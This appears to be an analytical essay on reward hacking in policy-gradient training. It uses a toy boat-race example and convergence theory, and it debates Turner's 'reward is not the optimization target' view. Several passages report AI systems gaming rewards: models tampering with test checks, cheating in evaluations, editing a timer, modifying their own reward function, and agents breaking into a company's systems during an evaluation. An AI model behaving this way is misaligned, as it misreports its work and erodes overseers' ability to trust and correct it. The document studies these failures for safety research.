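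Within such a limit, though, the best policies for the proxy may form a safe family. Khalaf and colleagues give the standard formula for these policies. It multiplies the reference probability of each option by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the option's proxy reward, and rescales the products to add up to one. A larger $\lambda$ allows more divergence. Suppose the boat's reference policy finishes 50 percent of the time, idles 49 percent of the time and exploits 1 percent of the time.

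| $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Finish | Idle | Exploit | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 1.75 |

The true return peaks at a $\lambda$ of about 1.5. A divergence limit of 0.28 would therefore make the rewards unhackable on this one-parameter family, because both returns rise up to the limit. The rewards would still be hackable on the set of all policies within the limit. Moving half a percentage point of probability from idling to exploiting at the reference policy produces a divergence of only 0.001, but raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.005.

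A designer who relies on the limit needs to know that the system stays on the curve of best policies. Khalaf and colleagues point out that calculating those policies exactly is impractical for a language model, because the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Fine-tuning only approximates them, and the safety of the exact curve does not extend to nearby policies.

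### Removing an action

The boat's two rewards coincide if it never exploits (see the first section). But they are hackable if its probability of exploiting can take any value from zero to some cap $c$, however small, because the boat can move probability from idling to exploiting.

Hackability holds for any cap $c$ above zero, but the possible harm shrinks in proportion to $c$. The true return equals the proxy return minus three times the probability of exploiting, so a change that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true return by $3c$ or more. With a cap of one in a million, any loss is less than 0.000003.

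The probability does not have to be zero, as long as it cannot change. If the boat exploits 10 percent of the time under every policy, the proxy return is always 0.3 higher than the true return, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. A softmax network with adjustable preferences guarantees neither a zero probability nor a fixed one. The exponential of any finite preference is positive, so every action keeps some probability, and training can change it. Rounding may turn a very small probability into zero, but other parameter settings still give positive ones.

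A designer can remove an action completely only by blocking it outside the trained network. A fixed rule could delete exploiting from the list of options before the boat chooses, or a barrier could close off the lagoon. Blocking the action makes the rewards unhackable only if the true and proxy rewards never rank two of the remaining policies in opposite orders. Suppose the boat can also drift slowly along the course, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.4. The rewards are then hackable even without exploiting, because switching from drifting to finishing 45 percent of the time and otherwise idling raises the proxy return from 0.4 to 0.45 and lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0.45.

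Blocking an exploit is harder in a language model, because the exploit is usually a long sequence of tokens that the model could write in many ways. Deleting one token from the vocabulary may leave the other versions available. A restriction makes a hackable proxy unhackable only if it removes every reversed pair, meaning two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Removing an action completely can do this, and so can training only one parameter, if it is the right one. Low-rank fine-tuning, finite precision and limits on divergence will almost always leave some reversed pairs, although they may reduce the harm.

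## Which policies policy-gradient training reaches

A network may be able to represent an exploit but never learn it. The gradient test in the previous section determines whether any small parameter change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, but training doesn't try every change. On average, each policy-gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, so the harm it does depends on how the true return changes in that direction.

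### The effect of one training step

As before, let $g$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gradients of the true and proxy returns at the current parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,g_{\text{proxy}}$ to the parameters. If the step is small, the two returns change by

$$\Delta J_{\text{proxy}} \approx \eta\,\|g_{\text{proxy}}\|^2, \qquad \Delta J \approx \eta\; g \cdot g_{\text{proxy}}.$$

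The proxy return rises unless its gradient is zero. The true return rises if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees and falls if it is more. As the previous section showed, any angle above zero is enough for hackability.

Suppose the policy in the toy boat race is a softmax over one preference per action. Each action's entry in the gradient is then the average push from the first section, which is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The table shows the gradient for three policies, with the actions in the order finish, idle, exploit.

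| Policy | True gradient | Proxy gradient | Inner product | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.33, 0, −0.33) | (0, −0.33, 0.33) | −0.11 | 120° |
| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | (0.25, −0.24, −0.01) | (0.24, −0.25, 0.01) | 0.12 | 6° |
| (0.99, 0, 0.01) | (0.02, 0, −0.02) | (−0.01, 0, 0.01) | −0.0004 | 180° |

The rewards and their hackability are the same in every row. A step of size 0.1 lowers the true return by about 0.011 when starting from equal probabilities, but raises it by about 0.012 when starting from the policy that rarely exploits. That policy can still improve a lot by finishing instead of idling, which earns more under both rewards.

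Once the boat has stopped idling, this improvement is no longer available, and the policy can raise the proxy return only by exploiting more. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions. Both are also very small, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the true return by only about 0.00004. Training on an unchanged proxy can thus raise the true return at first and lower it later, but the decline may be so slow that training ends before it matters.

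### How long a rare exploit takes to win

To see how slowly, suppose the boat never idles and exploits with probability $x$. Let $\tau$ be the step size times the number of steps. With exact gradients and small steps, the formula above gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = 2x^2(1-x)^2.$$

One factor of $x$ appears because the gradient for a rare action is small, and the other because a given change in preference adds little probability to a rare action. While $x$ is small, $1/x$ falls by about 2 per unit of $\tau$, so an exploit with starting probability $p$ takes over after roughly $1/(2p)$ units. That is 50 units for $p = 0.01$ and 500,000 for $p = 0.000001$. With a step size of 0.1, the second case takes five million steps.

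The exploit is barely visible until near the end. Its probability takes 54 units to rise from 1 to 50 percent, and stays below 10 percent for about 47 of them. It then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in 13 units. Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking can set in suddenly, and cite experiments in which the proxy and true returns rise together until the true return collapses. The toy race behaves like this even though its learning rule never changes.

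Idling makes the delay much longer. If the boat starts with probability 0.495 of finishing, 0.495 of idling and 0.01 of exploiting, the exploit takes over after about 400 units instead of 54. Finishing is common and earns more than average, so the policy's preference for it rises quickly. This lowers the probabilities of both idling and exploiting, and exploiting falls to about 0.3 percent before it recovers. The true return peaks at about 0.99 before half of the 400 units have passed. If the probability $p$ of exploiting starts at one in a million, idling increases the delay from 500,000 units to about 40 billion, because the delay then scales with $1/p^2$.

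Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give a similar example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to the best one after 100 iterations. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. They call the second start "bad", but it is the better one if the best action under the proxy is an exploit and the second best is what the designer wants.

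These delays depend on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient is a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains that, with exact rewards and a softmax table, it adds the step size times each action's reward to that action's preference. For the same reward, a rare action's preference therefore rises as much as a common one's. In the boat race without idling, the exploit's preference rises by one unit relative to that of finishing for each unit of $\tau$, so the exploit takes over after about $\ln(1/p)$ units: 4.6 for a starting probability of 1 percent and 13.8 for one in a million. Changing the algorithm cuts the second delay from 500,000 units to 14. This matters in practice because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used methods,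 descends from the natural gradient.

### Sampling and commitment

An exact gradient takes every action into account, including those the agent has never tried. Ordinary training learns only from the actions it samples. If the exploit's probability stays at $p$, the chance of never trying it in $N$ episodes is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

For $p = 0.000001$, the run of 10,000 samples in the first section had a 99 percent chance of missing the exploit. That chance falls to 37 percent after a million episodes and 0.005 percent after ten million. A small experiment can therefore miss an exploit that a large training run with the same reward and starting policy is almost certain to find.

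Trying the exploit once doesn't make the agent use it regularly. With plain policy gradient, a step size of 0.1 and the average reward as the baseline, one try raises the odds of the exploit relative to finishing by about 22 percent. If the exploit's initial probability was one in a million, the agent takes about 820,000 more episodes on average to try it again.

A sampled natural gradient, by contrast, divides the reward of the sampled action by that action's probability. This keeps the update correct on average but makes it very large when the sampled action is rare. With no baseline and a step size of 0.1, a single try of an exploit that had a 1 percent probability raises its preference by 20, enough to make the boat exploit almost every time.

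Each time the boat finishes, its preference for finishing rises by about 0.1 and its odds of exploiting fall by about 10 percent. If it kept finishing, its chances of exploiting would add up to about 0.1 over an endless run. So with the same proxy, starting policy and algorithm, roughly 90 percent of runs finish forever and 10 percent get stuck exploiting.

Researchers call this behaviour committal. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Beyond variance reduction*, using a natural gradient and a baseline of −1 on a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Both rewards are above the baseline, so each update makes whichever action the agent just tried more likely. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The agent settled on the worse action in 5 percent of trials at the smallest step size, 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest.

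Mei and colleagues proved in 2021 that a sampled natural gradient without a baseline has a positive probability of committing to any given action. They also found that, when the agent observes rewards without noise, an algorithm with no outside knowledge of which action is best must sometimes settle on the wrong one if its shortfall shrinks faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

One remedy for premature commitment is to use the policy's expected reward as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this can ensure that a sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy. The paper attributes the result to less committal updates and suggests that lower variance, the usual explanation, matters less. Chung and colleagues prove that continuing to sample every action with sufficient probability also helps.

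Both remedies help the optimiser find the best action under the proxy, so if that action is an exploit, they make training more likely to find it. In the boat race, an algorithm that commits too early usually produces the behaviour the designer wanted, and a better algorithm would not. This result is luck and is unreliable, because if the boat had started out exploiting most of the time, early commitment would have kept it exploiting.

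### What happens if training never stops

The convergence theorems concern training without a time limit. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that exact policy gradient with a tabular softmax policy converges to the best policy in any finite environment if training episodes can start in every state. Mei and colleagues (2020) add that the shortfall in expected return shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, with a constant that depends on the problem and the starting policy.

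Mei and colleagues show why the condition on starting states matters with an example made of separate single-state problems, where the agent can never move from one state to another. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for that state's preferences is always zero and the policy there never improves. For the same reason, the agent would not learn an exploit available only in such a state, as long as each state has its own parameters.

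Researchers have also proved convergence for sampled actions, in problems with one state and with many, though the proofs usually require step sizes that shrink over time or are sufficiently small. For problems with a single state, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) presents the first proof that plain sampled policy gradient with a constant step size reaches the best action, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends it to any constant step size. The proof uses the fact that, in a softmax table, each update to an action the agent has just tried contains a factor of one minus that action's probability, so the probability rises more slowly as it approaches one. Even if the agent tried the same action every time, the total probability of the others would fall no faster than $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to try something else again. The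 rest of the proof shows that the policy converges to the best action.

In the toy boat race, this means that plain policy gradient on the proxy converges to always exploiting, with probability 1, from any starting policy with finite preferences. If "reachable" meant reachable in the limit, the harmful policy would be reachable from every such starting policy.

But reaching the limit can take a very long time. In experiments reported in *Small steps no more*, an agent chose among four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 was still far from it, as were three of the ten at a step size of 1,000. These runs had become stuck near a worse action. The theorem guarantees that they would eventually leave it but doesn't limit how long that could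 take.

Environments with many states can be far slower, even with exact gradients. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built environments in which training starts in all states equally often, the initial policy gives every action the same probability, and no state has more than three actions. They proved that policy gradient still needs at least

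$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The bound holds when $\gamma$ is above 0.96 and there are enough states.

The environment contains a chain of key states. The policy can't learn the right action in one key state until it has nearly learned the right actions in the earlier ones. Before then, training pushes it toward the wrong action in that state. The number of training steps each key state needs is at least roughly the number needed by the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one key state needs 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

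An exploit that requires a long sequence of unusual actions, with no reward until the last, could be equally slow to learn. The behaviour the designer wants could be too, because the theorem applies to whichever policy earns the highest training reward. Li and colleagues also note that natural policy gradient avoids this delay, since the number of steps it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes another remedy, a penalty that keeps action probabilities away from zero. With the right penalty, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Like a better baseline, the penalty would also help training find rare exploits.

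### Shared parameters

All these theorems assume a separate preference for each action in each state. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many actions, which can permanently prevent training from reaching an exploit or make the exploit more likely before the agent has ever tried it.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies policies whose preferences for actions are weighted sums of a few fixed features. In two of its examples, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy has only two adjustable weights. In the first example, exact policy gradient always finds the best action. The second swaps the features of the two middle actions, and training from some starting points stops at the action with reward 8. Every gradual route from there to the best action passes through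 policies with lower returns.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether some choice of weights ranks the four actions in the same order as their rewards. Such weights exist in the first example but not in the second. This condition is a key part of their guarantee that training reaches the best action. How accurately the features can reproduce the rewards is a poor guide to whether training will succeed. In another pair of examples, the features reproduce the rewards perfectly, yet training can fail in one.

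In a one-parameter version of the boat race, the preference for exploiting is $\theta$, the preference for idling is 0 and the preference for finishing is $-\theta$. A very large $\theta$ makes the boat exploit almost always, and a very negative one makes it finish almost always, so the rewards are hackable on this family of policies. But to get from finishing to exploiting, the boat has to pass through policies that idle more, which lowers the proxy return. If the boat starts out finishing more than two thirds of the time, exact training with small steps moves it towards always finishing, however long training lasts. If it starts out finishing less often, it ends up always exploiting.

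Sharing parameters can also make an exploit more likely. Suppose one parameter raises the boat's preference for finishing and raises its preference for exploiting twice as much, perhaps because both involve steering towards targets. The boat starts with probability 0.495 of finishing, 0.495 of idling and 0.01 of exploiting. It tries only finishing and idling, and learns to finish five times as often as it idles. The odds of exploiting against idling grow by a factor of 25, which raises the probability of exploiting from 1 percent to about 8 percent, even though the boat has never tried it. The estimate $e^{-Np}$ fails here because it requires $p$ to stay fixed until the first try.

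An experiment with a language model suggests that something similar happens in practice. *Steering RL Training*, a report on reward hacking in coding tasks, tested screening, in which a monitor removes answers that hack the reward before the network updates its parameters. Even with a perfectly accurate monitor, the trained models hacked 0.9 percent of the time, compared with about zero before training. The report links this to answers that screening left in place, in which the model solved the problem correctly but also tried to tamper with the check on its answer. These answers earned rewards and became more common during training, and full hacks rose slowly along with them.

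### How far training moves a language model

For language models, the starting probability comes from everything the model learned before reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the model almost never showed before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. This suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent and lost some of the rarer ones.

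Repeated attempts can reveal small values of $p$. In 256 attempts, a model has a 92 percent chance of producing an answer at least once if the answer's probability is 1 percent per attempt, but only a 0.03 percent chance if it is one in a million. A solution that never appears in a test of this size may still appear in a training run with millions of samples.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Yue and colleagues, finding that training usually loses more correct solutions than it adds. *ProRL* (2025), however, reports that after longer training on more varied tasks, some models solved problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Both results may be right for the runs studied, since more training gives rare behaviour more chances to appear and more time to spread.

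*RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model, measured by KL divergence. This tendency would favour an exploit the model already produces occasionally over one that requires a very different policy. An exploit can also be closer to the original model than a correct answer to a hard problem, so the tendency doesn't inherently favour honest solutions.

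### Exploit rates during training

*Steering RL Training* measured how quickly a rare exploit can spread. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems and left a loophole in the scoring that let an answer interfere with its own test. The proxy gave full marks for passing the test, and the true standard was whether the program also passed the original tests. The prompt named the testing function but did not explain the loophole.

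Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. On the evaluation problems, the trained models hacked 79 percent of the time, and another 14 percent of the time they gave a correct answer but also tried to interfere with the test. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0 percent of the time.

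The sampling formula helps explain why no run missed the exploit. If each step used 256 answers, the most natural reading of the reported batch size, a rate of 0.09 percent gives one hack or attempt every four or five steps, and about 18 in the first 80 steps. The chance of seeing none in those 80 steps would be about one in 100 million. Correct answers were also rare, so a successful hack scored well above average and training strongly reinforced it.

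Training always used the same name for the testing function, but the evaluation varied it. The models still hacked, so they had learned something more general than the exact answers rewarded in training. Towards the end of some runs, outright hacks increasingly replaced correct answers that included an attempted hack. Both received the same proxy reward, so the reward did not favor solving the problem.

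Other studies make the exploit more likely before reinforcement learning begins. The fine-tuning examples in *Countdown-Code*, described in the previous section, had this effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a study of its own production training, Anthropic used documents or prompts to give a model information about possible hacks before reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and the model learned to hack them. This design is useful for studying how hacking affects a model, but it provides less evidence about how often ordinary training would discover the hacks unaided. In *Steering RL Training*, the model had to discover the hack itself, though the study covers only one small model and a loophole that the researchers introduced.

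Exploits also turn up in models much larger than Qwen3-4B. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores cheating. The scoring rule could hardly matter this much if cheating were rare. But testing a finished model can't show when in training cheating became common or how likely it was at the start.

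*Steering RL Training* also shows that small differences in the reward can determine whether an exploit spreads. Besides screening, the researchers tried subtracting a penalty whenever a monitor flagged an answer as a hack. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged hack gained nothing by passing the test. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about zero. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10 percent of the time, the model learned to hack in one of the three runs.

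If the monitor misses one hack in ten, hacks still earn a tenth of the full reward on average. On problems that the model solves less than 10 percent of the time, hacking can therefore earn more on average than the model's usual answers, and the policy-gradient update then reinforces it even though the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks. The researchers observed this failure in one run and concluded that the penalty must push the average reward for hacking below what most incorrect answers receive.

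Across all the monitors they tried, hacking in most runs either stayed near zero or rose to between 40 and 60 percent. Runs with identical settings could end differently, because an early hack that the monitor missed made further hacks more likely. The monitor's accuracy alone didn't determine the outcome. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right only 80 percent of the time during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. The researchers suggest that it may have been detecting behaviour that leads up to hacking, in which case the penalty would have made the exploit less likely before the model used it.

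## Whether treating reward as reinforcement makes hackability irrelevant

Training on a hackable proxy can end well or badly, depending on where the policy starts and which behaviours it samples. This suggests an argument for dismissing the theorem altogether. If a reward only strengthens or weakens behaviour that has already occurred, its ranking of behaviour that never occurs has no effect on the network, and errors in that part of the ranking may not matter.

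This argument's view of reward comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward changes the network and need not become the network's goal. Later that year, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* extended the point to training losses in general, comparing a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

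Nobody seems to have published this as an argument against the hackability theorem. Reconstructed from Turner's essays, it would run as follows:

1. A reward affects a network only through updates computed on behaviour that occurs in training.
2. The hackability theorem compares policies whether or not training produces them.
3. Training does not reach the policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree badly.
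4. So hackability alone is no reason to reject a reward.

Turner makes the claim about updates. He also argues that theorems about convergence to an optimal policy don't describe real agents, which gives some support to the claim about what training reaches. His advice to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise is close to the argument's conclusion. But he was writing about whether trained agents come to want reward, and applying his view to hackability requires a further inference.

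### Two rewards that train the same network

The toy boat race shows how much of the argument is correct. Suppose we train two copies of the earlier boat, which at first exploits only once in a million episodes. One copy trains on the proxy and the other on the true reward, with the same random numbers and the average reward so far as the baseline. Both rewards give 1 for finishing and 0 for idling, so every update and every parameter is the same in both runs until a boat first exploits. After 10,000 episodes, there is a 99 percent chance that the two networks are still identical.

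The proxy is hackable and the true reward is perfect by definition, but the choice between them makes no difference in almost every run. In those runs, a designer who rejected the proxy only because it was hackable would have gained nothing. Skalse and colleagues infer too quickly that hackable rewards are unsafe when they say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". They are more careful in their introduction, where they say that the strictness of their definitions weakens this conclusion.

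The example also counts against relying on reinforcement for safety. The true reward would have penalised exploiting, but the boat never tried it during training. If the boat later races on a course where the lagoon is easier to find, neither network will have learned to avoid it. Rewards that differ only on untried behaviour have the same effect on the network, so its behaviour in new situations depends on how it generalises from what it tried.

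### Rewards that choose between networks

Reward acts through selection as well as through updates. Developers often train several networks and use the reward to choose which one to keep.

An earlier example described a boat trained by a sampled natural gradient, where about 10 percent of runs got stuck exploiting and the rest finished. Deploying one run at random gives an expected true return of 0.8. If the designer instead trains 12 boats and keeps the one with the highest proxy return, the chance that at least one of them exploits is

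$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72,$$

and the designer will pick an exploiting boat whenever there is one. The expected true return falls to about −0.44. Each update was computed exactly as before, so the entire drop comes from the choice between finished networks.

Choosing among 12 runs is weak selection by the standards of training, because it can raise the chance of an outcome by at most a factor of 12. An exploit that comes to dominate one run in a million would still reach deployment only about 12 times in a million. Best-of-$n$ sampling also uses a reward without updating the network, by choosing among finished answers. The argument can allow for both cases if its first premise is that a reward has an effect only through outputs that the system actually produces and the reward scores. That premise is hard to dispute, and the remaining disagreement is about what the system will produce.

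### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known objection to Turner's view in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, and that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything. But he argued that a network that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than one that simply tries to complete the task. Because gradient descent favours higher scores, he expects it to select the reward-seeking network over time. He considers a lower training loss a strong reason to expect one network over another, even though gradient descent is local and imperfect.

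Turner's essay had already answered a version of this. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things, so selecting for something does not guarantee a creature that pursues it. He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching goals and reaching red objects.

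This answer works as long as reward comes only with the intended behaviour, as it does for a boat that only finishes or idles. Once the boat has circled and earned 2 points without finishing, the updates favour circling over finishing. Turner's point explains why training need not produce an agent that wants reward, but it doesn't show that the intended behaviour will survive training after another behaviour has scored higher.

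Christiano also doubted that the network would have to find anything rare. He argued that unless designers take extraordinary care, reward already differs from task completion in ordinary behaviour. For example, suppose a grader approves 30 percent of a model's confident wrong answers but never approves "I don't know". A model that already gives both kinds of answer will start learning to guess from the first batch. The reinforcement argument is stronger for rare exploits like the boat's, because training may miss them.

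In reply, Turner said that his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own training. He described an agent trained to collect raspberries, worth 1 point each, that now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can avoid the maze and never receive that update. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward, and would go and get it.

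Current policy-gradient theory can't settle this dispute because it doesn't model agents that anticipate their updates. Even if Turner is right about such agents, their foresight would protect whatever they already prefer. An agent that had learned to circle the lagoon could use that foresight to avoid the races that would teach it to finish.

Christiano also asked how gradient descent could ever create a new way of thinking if it only strengthened existing ones. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, somehow went from tracking statistical associations between words to handling their meanings. Turner answered that a language model learning to predict text gets an exact gradient towards the right output, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's own actions determine what it learns from. This difference is smaller for a language model that has already learned from text about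 cheating, testing and scoring before reinforcement learning begins.

### Reversals close to the current policy

Another objection to the argument is that the theorem also applies to policies near the base policy. As shown earlier, a hackable proxy stays hackable on any neighbourhood of a base policy, however small. The policies that training reaches next are in such a neighbourhood, so some of the reversed pairs are always nearby.

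The reply is that nearby reversals may be tiny and training may not follow them. For example, the boat that rarely exploits mostly learns to finish instead of idling, which raises both the proxy and true returns.

Tiny reversals matter when training follows them repeatedly. Changing the boat's action probabilities by at most 0.01 lowers the true return by at most 0.02, but 100 such steps can take the boat from always finishing to always exploiting, for a total loss of 2. Limiting the distance from a fixed reference policy bounds the total loss, whereas limiting only the size of each step does not. The small-neighbourhood version of the theorem shows that harm can begin from almost any policy, but whether it continues depends on the direction of the updates.

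### Whether training stays away from exploits

The remaining premise, that training doesn't reach the badly misranked policies, is a claim about particular models and environments. Skalse and colleagues chose not to assume this. Turner supports it with a thought experiment about drugs. The classic algorithm value iteration keeps an estimate of the future reward available from each state and repeatedly passes these estimates back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, enough passes would send the agent across the world to take it. Turner argues that real people and agents don't behave this way because they don't try everything, and that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. He concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little".

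That conclusion is too strong for many of the systems that people train. A robot in the street can't safely try everything, but a simulated boat can catch fire and restart a million times, and a language model can similarly practise on coding problems over and over. The softmax policies in the convergence theorems don't need to try each action deliberately either, because they give every action some probability of being sampled. Turner is right that a theorem about the limit may be uninformative about a run of realistic length, but the boat that starts by exploiting 1 percent of the time gets close to its limit after a few hundred units of training.

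His second essay contains a better illustration, although he uses it for a different purpose. *Inner and outer alignment* quotes a magazine summary of a case from a 1986 medical paper. Doctors had placed an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain and given her a button to control it. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene to spend whole days pressing the button. She developed an open sore on the finger that adjusted the current.

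Turner concludes that good values don't require a reward that nobody can exploit, because human reward circuitry is easy to game and people still turn out with decent values. Most people never gain access to the button, and the circuit's flaw does them no comparable harm. But the woman's behaviour changed drastically once she had access. The example supports the claim that a hackable reward can produce good behaviour, but it also shows how much can depend on keeping the exploit out of reach. Turner accepts this for machines. Because an AI might press its reward button while exploring early in training, he says designers should keep the button away until the AI can understand what pressing it would do.

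The more complicated an exploit is, the less likely training is to reach it. If a policy chooses uniformly among ten actions, it produces a particular sequence of 30 actions once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so a billion episodes would almost certainly miss it. Simple, general exploits, like the test tampering in *Steering RL Training*, can earn reward on many tasks, and each of those tasks gives training another opportunity to reinforce them.

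The opposing view is that this kind of luck will not last as systems improve. On this view, "hacking" is a misleading word, because training has found behaviour that really does get a high reward, and the reward itself is at fault. Designers who block an exploit make it harder to reach but leave the reward's other mistakes in place. Developers also keep giving models longer tasks, more tools and more training, which puts more exploits within reach.

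The sampling formula from the previous section supports part of this. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each episode, a run of a million episodes has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. If a richer environment contains 10,000 equally rare exploits, the same run would find 10 on average, and the chance of finding none falls to about 0.005 percent. The designer could therefore be right that training will miss any particular exploit but wrong that it will miss them all.

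Training can reach an exploit much sooner when the task is impossible. Suppose the course is blocked so that the boat can only idle or exploit, and exploiting has a starting probability of one in a million. With exact gradients, the exploit takes over after about 250,000 units of training. When the boat can also finish, and starts out finishing and idling equally often, the same exploit takes about 40 billion units, because training reinforces finishing instead. A single broken task in a training set can therefore teach an exploit much sooner than the working tasks would.

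Training may still miss the exploits in a short run with a well-chosen starting policy, and the measured exploit rates in the previous section range from about zero to most answers. The premise can be true of a particular training run, but to rely on it, a designer needs evidence from that run or a very similar one.

### Valuing reward and exploiting it

Two claims often get run together in debates about Turner's essays. One is that trained agents do not value reward. The other is that their behaviour does not exploit the reward's mistakes. They are independent, as the boat shows:

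| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims at reward** | finishes because it expects finishing to earn the most points | circles because it expects circling to earn the most points |
| **Does not aim at reward** | finishes because finishing was reinforced | circles because circling was reinforced |

The toy boat's policy consists of three numbers, one preference per action. It doesn't represent reward and can't plan to obtain it. The boat still learns to exploit, because exploiting earned more points whenever it tried. Hackability concerns only the columns of the table, since the definition compares the returns of policies and doesn't refer to their internal workings.

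Turner makes a similar distinction in a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He separates reward optimisation, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, in which it satisfies the stated task in an unintended way, such as by hard-coding the answers to a set of unit tests. He argues that almost all of the reward hacking seen in language models is specification gaming, so it doesn't refute his original essay. By the same reasoning, the original essay doesn't show that models won't game their specifications.

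His evidence that models don't seek reward is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.024 percent, which is good evidence that it had no strong drive to change its reward. But even a rate that low might be enough for further training to reinforce the behavior. The model in *Steering RL Training* hacked or tried to hack at roughly four times that rate before training, and hacking took over within 100 steps. If Claude's training had continued in a setting where modifying the reward function earned more reward than honest work, its lack of interest in reward might not have lasted long or mattered much.

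The two categories can also be hard to tell apart. A commenter on the later essay described an AI that was told to minimise the time a function took and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. The classification doesn't matter for hackability, because the behaviour scores high and the function is no faster. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward process as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle prohibit it if the state recorded the effects of tampering.

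A model's motives are hard to infer from its behaviour. Turner notes that a model may write that it wants a higher reward because it is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, because it is imitating what it has read about AIs, or because it really values reward. A July 2026 incident is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might do this because it values a high score or because it wants to know what counts as completing the task.

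A third commenter on Turner's later essay suggested a middle position, that in some contexts models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", but their idea of the task is closer to what earned reward than to what people intended. Such a model would not seize control of its reward signal, but it might well edit the tests.

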